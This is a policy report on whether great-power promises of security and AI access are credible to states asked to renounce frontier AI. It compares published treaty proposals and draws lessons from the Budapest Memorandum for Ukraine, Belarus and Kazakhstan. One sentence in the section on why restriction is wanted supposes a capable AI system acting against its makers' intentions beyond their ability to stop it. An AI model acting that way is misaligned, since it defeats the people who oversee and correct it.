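# Credibility of great-power promises to states asked to give up frontier AI

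## What giving up frontier AI means and what can be promised in return

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. In late 2026 a handful of American companies make the leading models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Under several published proposals, most other states would stop this work or never start it, in return for something from one of the two great powers. This report calls the great power the promisor and the state that agrees not to develop frontier AI the renouncing state. No state has publicly signed a renunciation of this kind.

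A state that renounced frontier AI would give up only the most capable models. Its hospitals and ministries could keep using AI, and its universities could keep training small models. But which models count as frontier changes over time. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University on South Korea's plans: "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

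The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have very likely happened since. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, a treaty could ban training above a fixed number of FLOP that matched the frontier at signing but was 25 times below it two years later, so the renouncing state would be giving up more each year without any amendment to the treaty.

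### What training takes

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of numbers and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the output. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in one data center or a few linked ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI research institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

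*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading chip cluster would cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. These figures leave out most of what a developer spends, so a government that budgeted only for the training run would fall far short. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Part of that money pays for serving customers, but Epoch AI estimates that even within research and development, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

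Training is also a fixed cost, the same for a country of five million people as for one of three hundred million, whereas the cost of running a finished model grows with use. This is much of the reason small states import AI.

Researchers and data are spread more evenly across countries than chips are. By Abecassis and colleagues' count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. Most training data is public, and the expensive part is paying experts for labeling. Know-how is harder to measure. Much of it is knowing which experiments failed, and the teams that have it are those that have done the work recently. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta, despite abundant chips and data, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers.

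### Holding the weights and renting the model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without its owner, alter it and keep it for good. Under hosted access, the owner keeps the file on its own servers, and the customer sends requests over the internet and gets answers back. The owner can switch the service off.

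Governments learned in 2026 that the United States can cut off access to frontier AI, when it temporarily blocked access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Reactions abroad focused more on Washington's "kill switch" than on the model's dangers, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that drew on a workshop that June. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will one day stop selling outside developers any access to their most capable models.

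Some companies publish their models' weights, which makes the models "open-weight." The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release its weights within two weeks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Companies and governments could then run the model on their own systems. Nobody can switch off a copy that a state already has, but the copy will fall behind newer models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on Epoch AI's index of capability. Licences can also restrict use. Kan and colleagues note that a business making more than $20 million a year from serving models must negotiate separately with Moonshot before it offers Kimi K3. Having this year's weights also gives a state no claim on next year's, so a state that cannot train its own models depends on others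 continuing to publish theirs.

### Who can do the work in late 2026

Epoch AI counts five developers as the frontier of late 2025, all of them American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. By its median estimates, each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit). OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of all the AI compute that has gone into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

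How far behind China is depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Then Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in a public ranking of text models, and Axios wrote that the American lead might have collapsed. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. For a state worried about security, the cyber result probably matters more than the ranking.

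Either way the gap is a matter of months, so China could make such promises too. It could promise models more easily than chips. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The next group is states that have real programs but are still far from the frontier. In France, Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, which ten Houten (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, calls Europe's most powerful open model. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* announces plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, about half of what OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

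South Korea set out to reach about 95% of the leading models' performance. Lee reports that it has since conceded that rapid progress elsewhere changed the situation, and that it will start a separate frontier program in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone is about fourteen times that amount. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, cites fear of losing access to foreign models as one reason for Seoul's hurry.

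Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates are also developing their own models. The Emirati effort relies heavily on American partners, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, which are helping to build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi.

Most other states depend on what these few produce. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated computing investment, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Some states acknowledge their limits. In November 2026, the head of the Seoul office of Singapore's Economic Development Board said that Singapore is not a suitable place to develop frontier models, according to *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026), a Korean survey of national strategies.

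The same agreement would therefore require much more of South Korea than of Singapore. Singapore does not plan to develop frontier AI, so it would lose only the option to do so later. South Korea would have to cancel a funded program and end its engineers' work on it.

### Why some people want most states to stay out

Advocates of restriction worry about misuse, loss of control and racing. Someone could use a capable model to break into power grids or design a pathogen, and every additional developer is another place from which weights can leak. A capable system could also act against its makers' intentions, and they might be unable to stop it. Developers who fear that a rival will build advanced AI first spend less time on testing, and that fear grows with the number of rivals. Carl Robichaud, who runs grantmaking on nuclear risk, touches on all three worries in the magazine Asterisk, where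 he argues for norms against technologies with clear paths to misuse or to escape from human control.

States asked to give up frontier AI often see catastrophic risks as remote compared with their dependence on foreign suppliers. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance observes this view in many middle powers and emerging economies. These states can also point out that the United States and China are themselves racing. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the two countries pressing on with ever more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

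Keeping South Korea or France out of frontier AI adds very little safety if the danger comes from the pace of the two leaders. It adds a good deal more if the danger comes from the number of places where someone could build, steal or release a dangerous model, and the case for compensating those states for staying out is then stronger.

### The nuclear template

The model for most of these ideas is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty provided for cooperation on civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers pledged to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline. Protection came mostly from outside the treaty. The United States gave security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons,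 and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. The bargain has done well at limiting the spread of weapons, with 191 parties to the treaty and nine countries that have nuclear weapons. It did worse on disarmament, and the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 warheads aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, from which this outline comes, also warns that the analogy breaks down quickly. Inspectors know what a safe civilian reactor looks like, but there is no comparable agreement about AI.

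### Four kinds of promise

The example state is an invented mid-sized country that agrees to close its national AI laboratory, which is some way behind the frontier. A promisor could offer it four different things in return. The wording of the promises below is also invented.

1. Not to attack or coerce. "The United States will not use armed force, cyberattacks or economic pressure against the example state." This is a security assurance: a political promise to respect a state or leave it alone, with no duty to defend it.
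2. To defend. "If anyone attacks the example state, the United States will come to its aid, with troops if necessary." This is a security guarantee, a commitment to act.
3. To supply. "The example state may use the best American models on the same day and at the same price as American customers." This is an access promise. It can cover hosted models, weights, chips or computing capacity, and these are worth very different amounts.
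4. To limit one's own use of AI. "China will not use its models to break into the computer systems of any state that has signed." This is the nearest relative of the disarmament pledge.

Drafters should distinguish an "assurance" from a "guarantee," though everyday English treats them as synonyms. An assurance is a promise not to do something, such as send troops across a border, while a guarantee is a promise to act if someone else does it. Ukraine received assurances but no guarantee in 1994, when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. The phrase "assured access," used in discussions of AI supply, adds to the confusion because it refers to access to models, not defense.

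The promises also differ in how easily the example state could detect a breach. It would notice an invasion, and it would notice within minutes if its hosted models stopped working, but it might never notice if its service became slightly worse than what American customers get. A promise about the promisor's own conduct is even harder to check, because the evidence is inside the promisor's data centers.

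All four share the same difficulty. The renouncing state gives up something that takes years to rebuild, in exchange for a promise. If the example state closed its laboratory for three years while training compute grew fivefold a year, the leading runs would be 125 times larger when it tried to come back, and its best researchers would be working elsewhere. The promisor could break its promise in an afternoon by ordering a service switched off, and a later government might well want to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, assurances matter less than leverage on both sides. The example state's laboratory was part of its leverage because it gave the promisor a reason to be generous, and the state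 loses that leverage once it signs.

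## Reading the offer: what existing proposals ask and promise

The published schemes for limiting who may develop frontier AI differ so much that a government could sensibly accept one and refuse the next. Five questions bring out the differences, and a government can put the same questions to a real offer:

1. Who stops, and who carries on?
2. What exactly may the renouncing state no longer do?
3. What does it get, and who has to provide it?
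4. What happens if somebody breaks the deal?
5. How can each side leave?

The invented example state plans a cluster of 27,500 accelerators, which are chips designed for AI, and its best models are about 12 months behind the frontier. The cluster's size is based on Noetra, a Japanese project that develops models for robots and factories and plans to use about that many of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In the invented offer, the United States asks the state to stop developing frontier AI for ten years and promises in return hosted access to American models and a security assurance against attack and coercion.

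Those terms leave unclear whether the example state may keep the cluster and run other people's models on it, which company has to provide the service, and what the state may do if the service stops.

### Who stops and who carries on

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, which would have to stop large training runs along with everyone else. It calls for other states to join because a halt by those two alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest developer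 caught up.

That estimate gives South Korea, or the example state, some bargaining power. But MIRI has also argued that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back states that refuse to join. If that is right, the coalition loses less when a state refuses, and so has less reason to offer concessions for joining.

A common halt would leave the members unequal, because companies could go on running the models they already had. The largest known training run used about 500 times the compute that the draft would allow for new ones, so American companies would keep models that the example state could never legally match. The United States and China would also run the agreement. Under Article III, they are at first the only members of the Executive Council, which acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the technical staff. Under Article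 IV, any training run above 10^22 FLOP in any member state needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely. Its Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and most decisions need only a majority. Every member state also has a vote in a yearly conference. The example state would give up the same training under either draft, but it would have a vote only under this one.

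*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that builds on American export controls and would let the great powers continue developing frontier AI. The states that make advanced AI chips would sell large quantities only to countries that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. No country would formally renounce anything, because compliant countries could buy chips and train models under supervision.

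The same paper also contains a plan for the United States and its allies to pool frontier training in one project, without China. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, whose partner countries are grouped into three tiers by how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon. If the example state were an American ally, it might become a junior partner in frontier AI, a better position than its offer gives it. Belfield acknowledges that critics could see the chips agreement as unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not, an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

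Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. A state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect a rival to corrupt its training runs, hack its data centers or, in an extreme case, bomb them. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. Its nonproliferation measures target terrorists and other rogue actors, so they ask no government to give up frontier AI. But its chip controls would affect every country that imports chips.

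Another proposal is for middle powers to start a pact without either superpower. It would take effect once the members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would accept limits on dangerous AI research and put rising pressure on anyone who continued it, including the United States and China. The pressure would start with export controls on AI hardware and could end in full economic isolation.

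What the example state gives up depends on whether the great powers also stop. If the United States carries on, the example state's laboratory, one year behind at signing, could be eleven years behind when the ten years end, assuming it resumes where it left off and has learned nothing from others. Hosted access would then be its only way to have frontier AI, and losing that access would do it more harm each year.

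If both great powers stop, the gap stays roughly where it was. Their restraint is the main thing the example state receives, so it can reasonably accept less in other benefits. But it then needs to know that they have stopped. Under Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft, a short-notice inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The technical staff must also pass everything they learn to those two governments, while the other members have no right to that information. In the companion draft, a majority of the 15-member council can approve an inspection, which is much better for a small state.

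### What the renouncing state may no longer do

A ban that sounds limited to frontier AI can cover much more. In Article II, Scher and colleagues prohibit training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP or further training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP, and they require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal restatement from May 2026, gives the same numbers.

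Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues set this limit low on purpose, partly because algorithms improve every year and get more capability from the same compute. A state that signed would therefore have to close even a program that aimed only at good national models, well short of the frontier.

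The example state's cluster could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP within hours. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips need about two years to perform that much computation. At the same speed per chip, 27,500 accelerators would need about ten hours, and Rubin chips are faster than H100s. The cluster would take about six minutes to pass 10^22 FLOP, the point where American and Chinese inspectors have to give their approval.

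The example state could probably still keep its cluster. Article V covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members have 120 days to move these chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would continuously check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. The methods listed in Article VII include devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, so Washington and Beijing could jointly switch off the cluster.

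Article VIII also restricts research on training methods that would bring general models closer to superintelligence or make them much cheaper to train, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. According to MIRI, narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation remain allowed. Article IX requires each member to have a domestic agency enforce these rules. The research restrictions may matter more to the example state than the limit on training runs, because its researchers could not keep up their skills on forbidden topics.

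The limits can also change after signing. The Director-General of the technical staff can alter the training thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council extends it. Under Article XIV, the Council can also amend the agreement without a vote of the other members. Those members may make recommendations, but the Council has no duty to adopt them. If the United States and China both wanted a lower threshold in year three, the example state would have to accept it or leave.

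Belfield asks for much less. The paper's compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and Belfield expects it to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. A country would have to regulate developers but not shut them down. Its companies would tell the government about frontier training runs in advance, protect their weights from theft and share the results of safety tests. The country would also have to track its most advanced chips.

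Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match an expert virologist. The ban would matter to Mistral in France. They also want sellers of high-end chips to apply for a licence that names the recipient, and trusted buyers to report every resale or move. The proposed middle-power pact would limit its members' chips, training and research through rules like those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft.

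The ban in the example state's offer sets no compute threshold. "Frontier AI" could mean models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, more than 10^26 FLOP, or whatever the leading companies are training in a given year. Under the first definition, the example state would have to close its laboratory. Under the last, it might be able to keep training models two years out of date, which could be good enough for most of its ministries.

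### What it gets, and who provides it

In the introductory part of their report, Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as benefits that could encourage states to join, but the draft's articles create a right to neither. The closest thing to a supply promise is in Article VI, which gives sales of AI chips between members a "presumption of approval." This means that the technical staff will normally let a sale through, but nobody is obliged to sell. Nvidia could still fill the example state's orders last, and the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

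Sales of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption. Both members of the Council must agree to each sale and consider the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out within a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a state long after the state withdrew. The restriction makes sense for enforcing a halt, but it also keeps the renouncing state dependent on imports.

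Under Article XIII, members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it, so a state that gave up frontier AI could not count on receiving models in return. The owners are mostly private companies, so hosted access for the example state would need either a separate contract with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or an American law that obliges companies to serve it. A promise from the US government alone would not be enough, because the models belong to the companies.

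The draft also has no general security assurance. Article XII lets members use force against dangerous AI work as a last resort, but forbids them to use this as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. The agreement does not promise a fully compliant member protection from invasion over another dispute or from trade pressure.

The Secure Chips Agreement offers a more concrete benefit. A compliant country may import large numbers of the best AI chips, and the International AI Agency is also meant to promote research, access and benefit-sharing. But the chip access is relief from a restriction that the same group of chip-making states imposes. Belfield calls access to chips both a carrot and a stick, and adds that stockpiling the best chips isn't useful because new generations overtake them within years or even months. So a country that had complied for five years would still depend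 on new shipments.

In their nonproliferation chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues offer the example state no payment. The incentive is that every state loses if terrorists get hold of dangerous models. Keeping those models from terrorists would be a real benefit to the example state, but it would get that benefit whether or not it closed its laboratory.

The middle-power pact needs no promise from a great power at the start. Its members would promise each other to impose penalties together and to share the losses from any retaliation. Washington could undermine the pact by pressuring members one at a time and rewarding the first to leave. Its proposers accept this objection and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, which the first version of the proposal did not include.

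### When somebody breaks the deal

Scher and colleagues describe in detail what happens to a state that develops AI in breach of the limits. Under Article XI, a state accused by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which under Article XII can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and strikes on facilities. Members agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate.

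These measures can also be used against states that never signed. Sales of AI chips to non-members are blocked by default, and anyone with credible evidence that a non-member is working toward superintelligence may act against it. Once such an agreement exists, the example state therefore has to compare joining with staying outside and losing its chip supply, not with its present situation.

A member could also complain about the United States or China under Article XI, which covers disputes about how a member implements the agreement, including the misuse of Protective Actions. But the complaint goes to the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If the United States disabled the example state's cluster on bad evidence, it could block a finding that this was a violation, even if China supported the finding. In the companion draft, the United States has one vote out of 15, so a majority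 could find against it.

Suppose instead that the United States kept the peace but stopped selling chips to the example state. None of the measures in Article XI would restore the supply. The Council can reprimand a member or act against dangerous AI work, but refusing to sell chips is not dangerous AI work and not clearly a violation. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but a member that loses that access has no remedy.

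Belfield, too, sets out no appeal or compensation for a certified country whose supplier refuses to deliver. A country that falls out of compliance loses access to advanced chips, and Belfield also considers chips that stop working without regular approval from abroad. If the country returns to compliance, the participating states "can reassess," which leaves the decision to them.

The middle-power pact is the only one of these schemes in which a great power that broke the limits would face penalties fixed in advance by other states. All members would impose the penalties at the same time, and they would get heavier as the forbidden work became more dangerous. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defense. But the penalties apply to dangerous AI research, so a superpower that kept to the limits could cut off a member's access to models without facing them.

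If the example state is caught secretly training a large model, the United States can end hosted access the same day, so it hardly needs a clause for that case. But if the United States ends access without cause, the example state has already closed its laboratory and has only a written assurance. A clause releasing the example state from the training ban after, say, thirty days without service would at least give it the legal right to start again.

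### How each side leaves

Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

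On paper this rule is the same for everyone, but a small state is easier to hold to it than a superpower. To leave, the example state would have to give up 27,500 accelerators, on top of the research program it gave up to join. The United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry's computing power under Chinese supervision, which is hard to imagine any president accepting. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons under sanctions.

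Belfield specifies no exit procedure. A country that stops complying loses its chips but may get them back later. The strategy of sabotage between superpowers rests on what each side can do to the other and requires no agreement, so there is nothing to withdraw from.

A ten-year term raises problems of its own, though it looks simpler. If the example state's ban and its access both end after ten years, it could be left with neither models nor a laboratory. Drafters would do better to let access continue for some years after the ban ends. If the United States leaves in year four, the example state needs to know whether the ban ends immediately and whether it will get anything for the four years it has lost.

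### Pax Silica, and what a signature commits a state to

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping that covers AI supply chains, from critical minerals and chips to computing capacity and models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in late June 2026 after France had at first opposed the idea. No signatory has to stop training models. Brookings considers the grouping useful for cooperation on chips, minerals and energy and as protection against Chinese pressure, but also sees it as a tool of American competition with China.

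In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of a wider American statement on AI from June. According to Brookings' account of the report, the draft describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a state cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had both joined that organization and signed Pax Silica.

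The draft has no date, Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it, and the State Department declined to comment. It is therefore weak evidence of American policy, but better evidence that officials were willing to consider reading an exclusive commitment into a declaration that states had already signed. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so the phrase could cover a joint AI project of Japan, South Korea and Europe that did not involve China.

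An exclusivity rule of this kind could harm the example state more than the ban on training. A state without its own laboratory can turn to Chinese models if American companies cut it off, or to a shared project with other middle powers. If the offer bars both options, the state's only source is hosted access from the United States, which can threaten to withdraw that access in any dispute. The offer should therefore list the organizations, suppliers and joint projects that stay open to the example state.

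The last row below is the invented offer, and the others are a real grouping and four published proposals.

| Scheme | Do the US and China stop? | What a smaller state gives up | What it gets | Remedy if the promisor fails to deliver | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft halt agreement | Yes, but they keep existing models and control the council | Training above 10^24 FLOP, some research, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s | Permission to buy chips and run existing models | None for lost access | 12 months' notice, chips removed or disabled |
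| Secure Chips Agreement | No | Unregulated frontier training | Permission to import advanced chips | None | None specified; lost chip access can return |
| Sabotage and chip controls | No, but each threatens the other's projects | Untracked chips; open weights of the most dangerous models | Less risk from terrorists | None | Nothing to leave |
| Middle-power pact | Yes, if the pressure works | Dangerous AI research | Joint penalties and shared costs | Penalties cover dangerous research, not lost access | Heavy penalties suggested |
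| Pax Silica | No | Possibly membership in rival groupings | Supply-chain cooperation | None reported | None reported |
| Example state's offer (invented) | No | Frontier AI for ten years | Hosted access and a security assurance | None yet | None yet |

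## Checking how security promises have held: Ukraine, Libya and Iran

The security assurance in the example state's offer closely resembles the one that Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom gave Ukraine in Budapest on December 5, 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan made the same bargain, so three states have lived with these terms for 32 years. Russia has been attacking Ukraine since 2014.

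### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) is just over two pages long. Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom make promises to Ukraine in the first five clauses, and the last clause binds all four states.

1. The three powers will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and "existing borders."
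2. They will not threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or political independence. Their weapons will never be used against it except in self-defense or otherwise in line with the UN Charter.
3. They will not use economic coercion "designed to subordinate to their own interest" the rights Ukraine has as a sovereign state.
4. They will seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used."
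5. They will not use nuclear weapons against any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has none, unless that state attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear power.
6. All four states "will consult" if a situation raises a question about these commitments.

Russia already owed Ukraine most of what it promised in the Budapest Memorandum. *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (Budjeryn and Bunn 2020), a summary of a Harvard conference in December 2019, traces the pledges on borders and force to the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. According to *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko 2025), Ukraine did gain two things. Russia recognized Ukraine's 1991 borders, including Crimea, without conditions for the first time, and the memorandum introduced a duty to consult that was in no earlier agreement.

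The Budapest Memorandum does not require anyone to send troops, weapons or money, or to impose sanctions on a signatory that breaks its word. Clause 4, the only one about help, requires the three powers to seek action from the Security Council, where each of them has a veto, and it applies only when nuclear weapons are involved. Russia took Crimea with conventional forces, so the clause arguably never applied. Clause 6 sets no deadline for a meeting and no penalty for staying away, and the memorandum gives no outside body the power to decide whether a signatory has broken the terms.

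American negotiators chose the word "assurances" for the 1994 Budapest Memorandum because they would not commit troops. The Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use words that mean "guarantees." Russia maintains that the memorandum is not legally binding. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014 to strengthen the case that it is.

Ukraine received more tangible benefits under a separate statement that the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed in January 1994. The United States agreed to pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers, and Russia agreed to supply reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads. By Budjeryn and Bunn's account, American money helped dismantle 176 missile complexes and 44 strategic bombers, and built housing for officers who had lost their posts. The United States also prepaid Russia's nuclear ministry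 so it could afford to deliver the fuel. These payments largely arrived while the warheads were leaving, when both sides still had something to withhold. The promises about borders and force had no end date, and by the time Russia broke them, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

The example state's offer roughly matches clauses 2 and 3. It does not even contain a duty to consult.

### What happened to the three states

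*Assurances Are Not Guarantees* (Hoffman, 2026) compares all three recipients of the Budapest assurances, while most writing on Budapest covers only Ukraine. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads and the third-largest arsenal in the world. Kazakhstan had some 1,410, along with 104 of the heaviest missiles the Soviet Union built. Belarus had 81 mobile intercontinental missiles. Together the three gave up more than 3,200 strategic warheads, all of which were in Russia by the end of 1996.

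The promise not to use force against Ukraine held for about twenty years. The consultation clause helped once, in 2003, when American diplomats took part in settling a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over Tuzla Island in the Black Sea. In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. The United States and the United Kingdom took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed the resolution, and the UN General Assembly then backed Ukraine's territorial integrity by a large majority. The two powers and Ukraine also called consultations under clause 6, but Russia refused to attend. By early 2020, the war Russia fueled in Ukraine's eastern Donbas region had killed 13,000 people.

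On February 19, 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would call for consultations for the fourth and last time. The full-scale invasion began five days later, and no meeting took place. The consultation clause had worked only when Russia was willing to talk.

Ukraine now wants to join NATO and has signed 28 bilateral security agreements in the meantime, which its officials describe as supplements. Bill Clinton, who signed the Budapest Memorandum for the United States, wrote on December 5, 2026 that Ukraine had done its part and had every right to expect the other signatories to do theirs, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

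Belarus gave up its nuclear weapons without the long bargaining that Ukraine went through, and finished in November 1996. It stayed free of them for about 25 years. After a contested election in August 2020 and Western sanctions, Belarus moved closer to Russia. About 30,000 Russian troops arrived for exercises in February 2022 and joined the attack on Kyiv from Belarus. Three days after the invasion began, a referendum removed the constitution's description of Belarus as a nuclear-free zone and neutral state. Russian tactical nuclear weapons arrived by June 2023.

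The Belarusian defense minister justified this by accusing the other promisors of failing to honor the memorandum. He presumably had the sanctions and clause 3 in mind. The text gave the government the excuse it wanted, although the argument is weak. Western governments imposed the sanctions over a disputed election, and the clause covers only coercion meant to gain an advantage for the coercer.

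Kazakhstan has not been invaded, but it has a 7,644-kilometer border with Russia, and about 80% of its oil exports pass through a pipeline that Russia has disrupted several times since 2022. In June 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sitting beside Vladimir Putin in St. Petersburg, declined to recognize the breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine. Within a day Konstantin Zatulin, a senior member of the Russian parliament, brought up Kazakhstan's ethnic Russians and warned that without friendship "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine." Kazakhstan has never publicly named Russia as a violator of the Budapest Memorandum. It spreads its risks instead, and in June 2025 it awarded reactor projects to both a Russian company and a Chinese one.

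### Whether states should still accept assurances

Hoffman concludes that the United States and its allies should stop offering assurances of this kind, and that any future agreement to give up nuclear weapons should be a binding treaty with defined enforcement. Hoffman also recommends that Washington announce it will make no such agreement without a timetable for joining an alliance or a commitment equal to NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Hoffman's evidence is that the same terms failed three states in three different ways and never succeeded.

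Ukraine supports this conclusion more strongly than Belarus or Kazakhstan does. Belarus's own government changed sides, and it is hard to see which clause could have prevented that. Members of an alliance can change sides too. Kazakhstan has kept its borders for 32 years. Hoffman attributes this to Russian forbearance and is probably right, but the outcome would look much the same if the promise had worked.

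Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan are not very independent cases, because each has the same dangerous neighbor, Russia. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia made promises to all three states, and in only one of these nine pairs, Russia and Ukraine, has the promisor sent its army against the recipient. But the United States and the United Kingdom never had a reason to attack any of the three, so their good record is little evidence of how they would have behaved if they had.

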